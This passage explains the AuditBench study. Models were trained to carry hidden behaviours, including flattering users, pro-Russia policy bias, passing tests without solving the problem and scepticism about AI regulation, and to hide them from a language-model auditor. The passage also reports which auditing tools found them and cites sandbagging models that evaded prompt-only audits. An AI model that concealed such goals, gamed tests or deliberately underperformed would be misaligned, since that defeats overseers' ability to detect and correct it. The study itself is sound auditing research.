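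Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flattered users, some favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. They taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

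The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

The auditor found the hidden behaviour 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write varied openings, which the investigated model continued as plain text, and it needed no access to the investigated model's internals. Labeled autoencoder directions gave little benefit on any type of model.

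The autoencoder's labels did help in one case, a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditor found this behaviour in one of 16 investigations with chat alone and in eight of 16 with the autoencoder. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the bias appeared. Labels are meant to help in this way, by prompting questions that nobody had thought to ask. But with each of three other tools, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, and two of those tools worked only through prompts.

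In another case, the auditor failed even though the labels were relevant. For the model that wrote code to pass specific tests, one direction's label described the input and output formats of programming competition problems. The auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked whether the model was cheating on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases like this, where a tool supplies relevant evidence but the auditor doesn't reach the right conclusion.

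The design of the autoencoder test may also have limited what it could find. The tool recorded the model's embeddings on 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in particular situations might not activate any relevant direction on those prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues also used an existing autoencoder for Llama 3.3, the model they started from. If their training created a new category, such as "requests from people the model should favour", that autoencoder could not have learned a direction for it. It could still show a combination of older directions, as it did for AI regulation.

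The results depended strongly on how the researchers trained the models. When they taught a behaviour with example conversations and used the stronger method to prevent confessions, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training like theirs changes a small part of a model's representations, which may make the changes easier to detect. Behaviours that arise by accident in a large model could therefore be harder to find.

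However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment in which auditors who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones deliberately performing below their ability. A model that consistently hides a skill may give the same answers as one that lacks it, and an overseer would then need evidence from inside the model to tell them apart.
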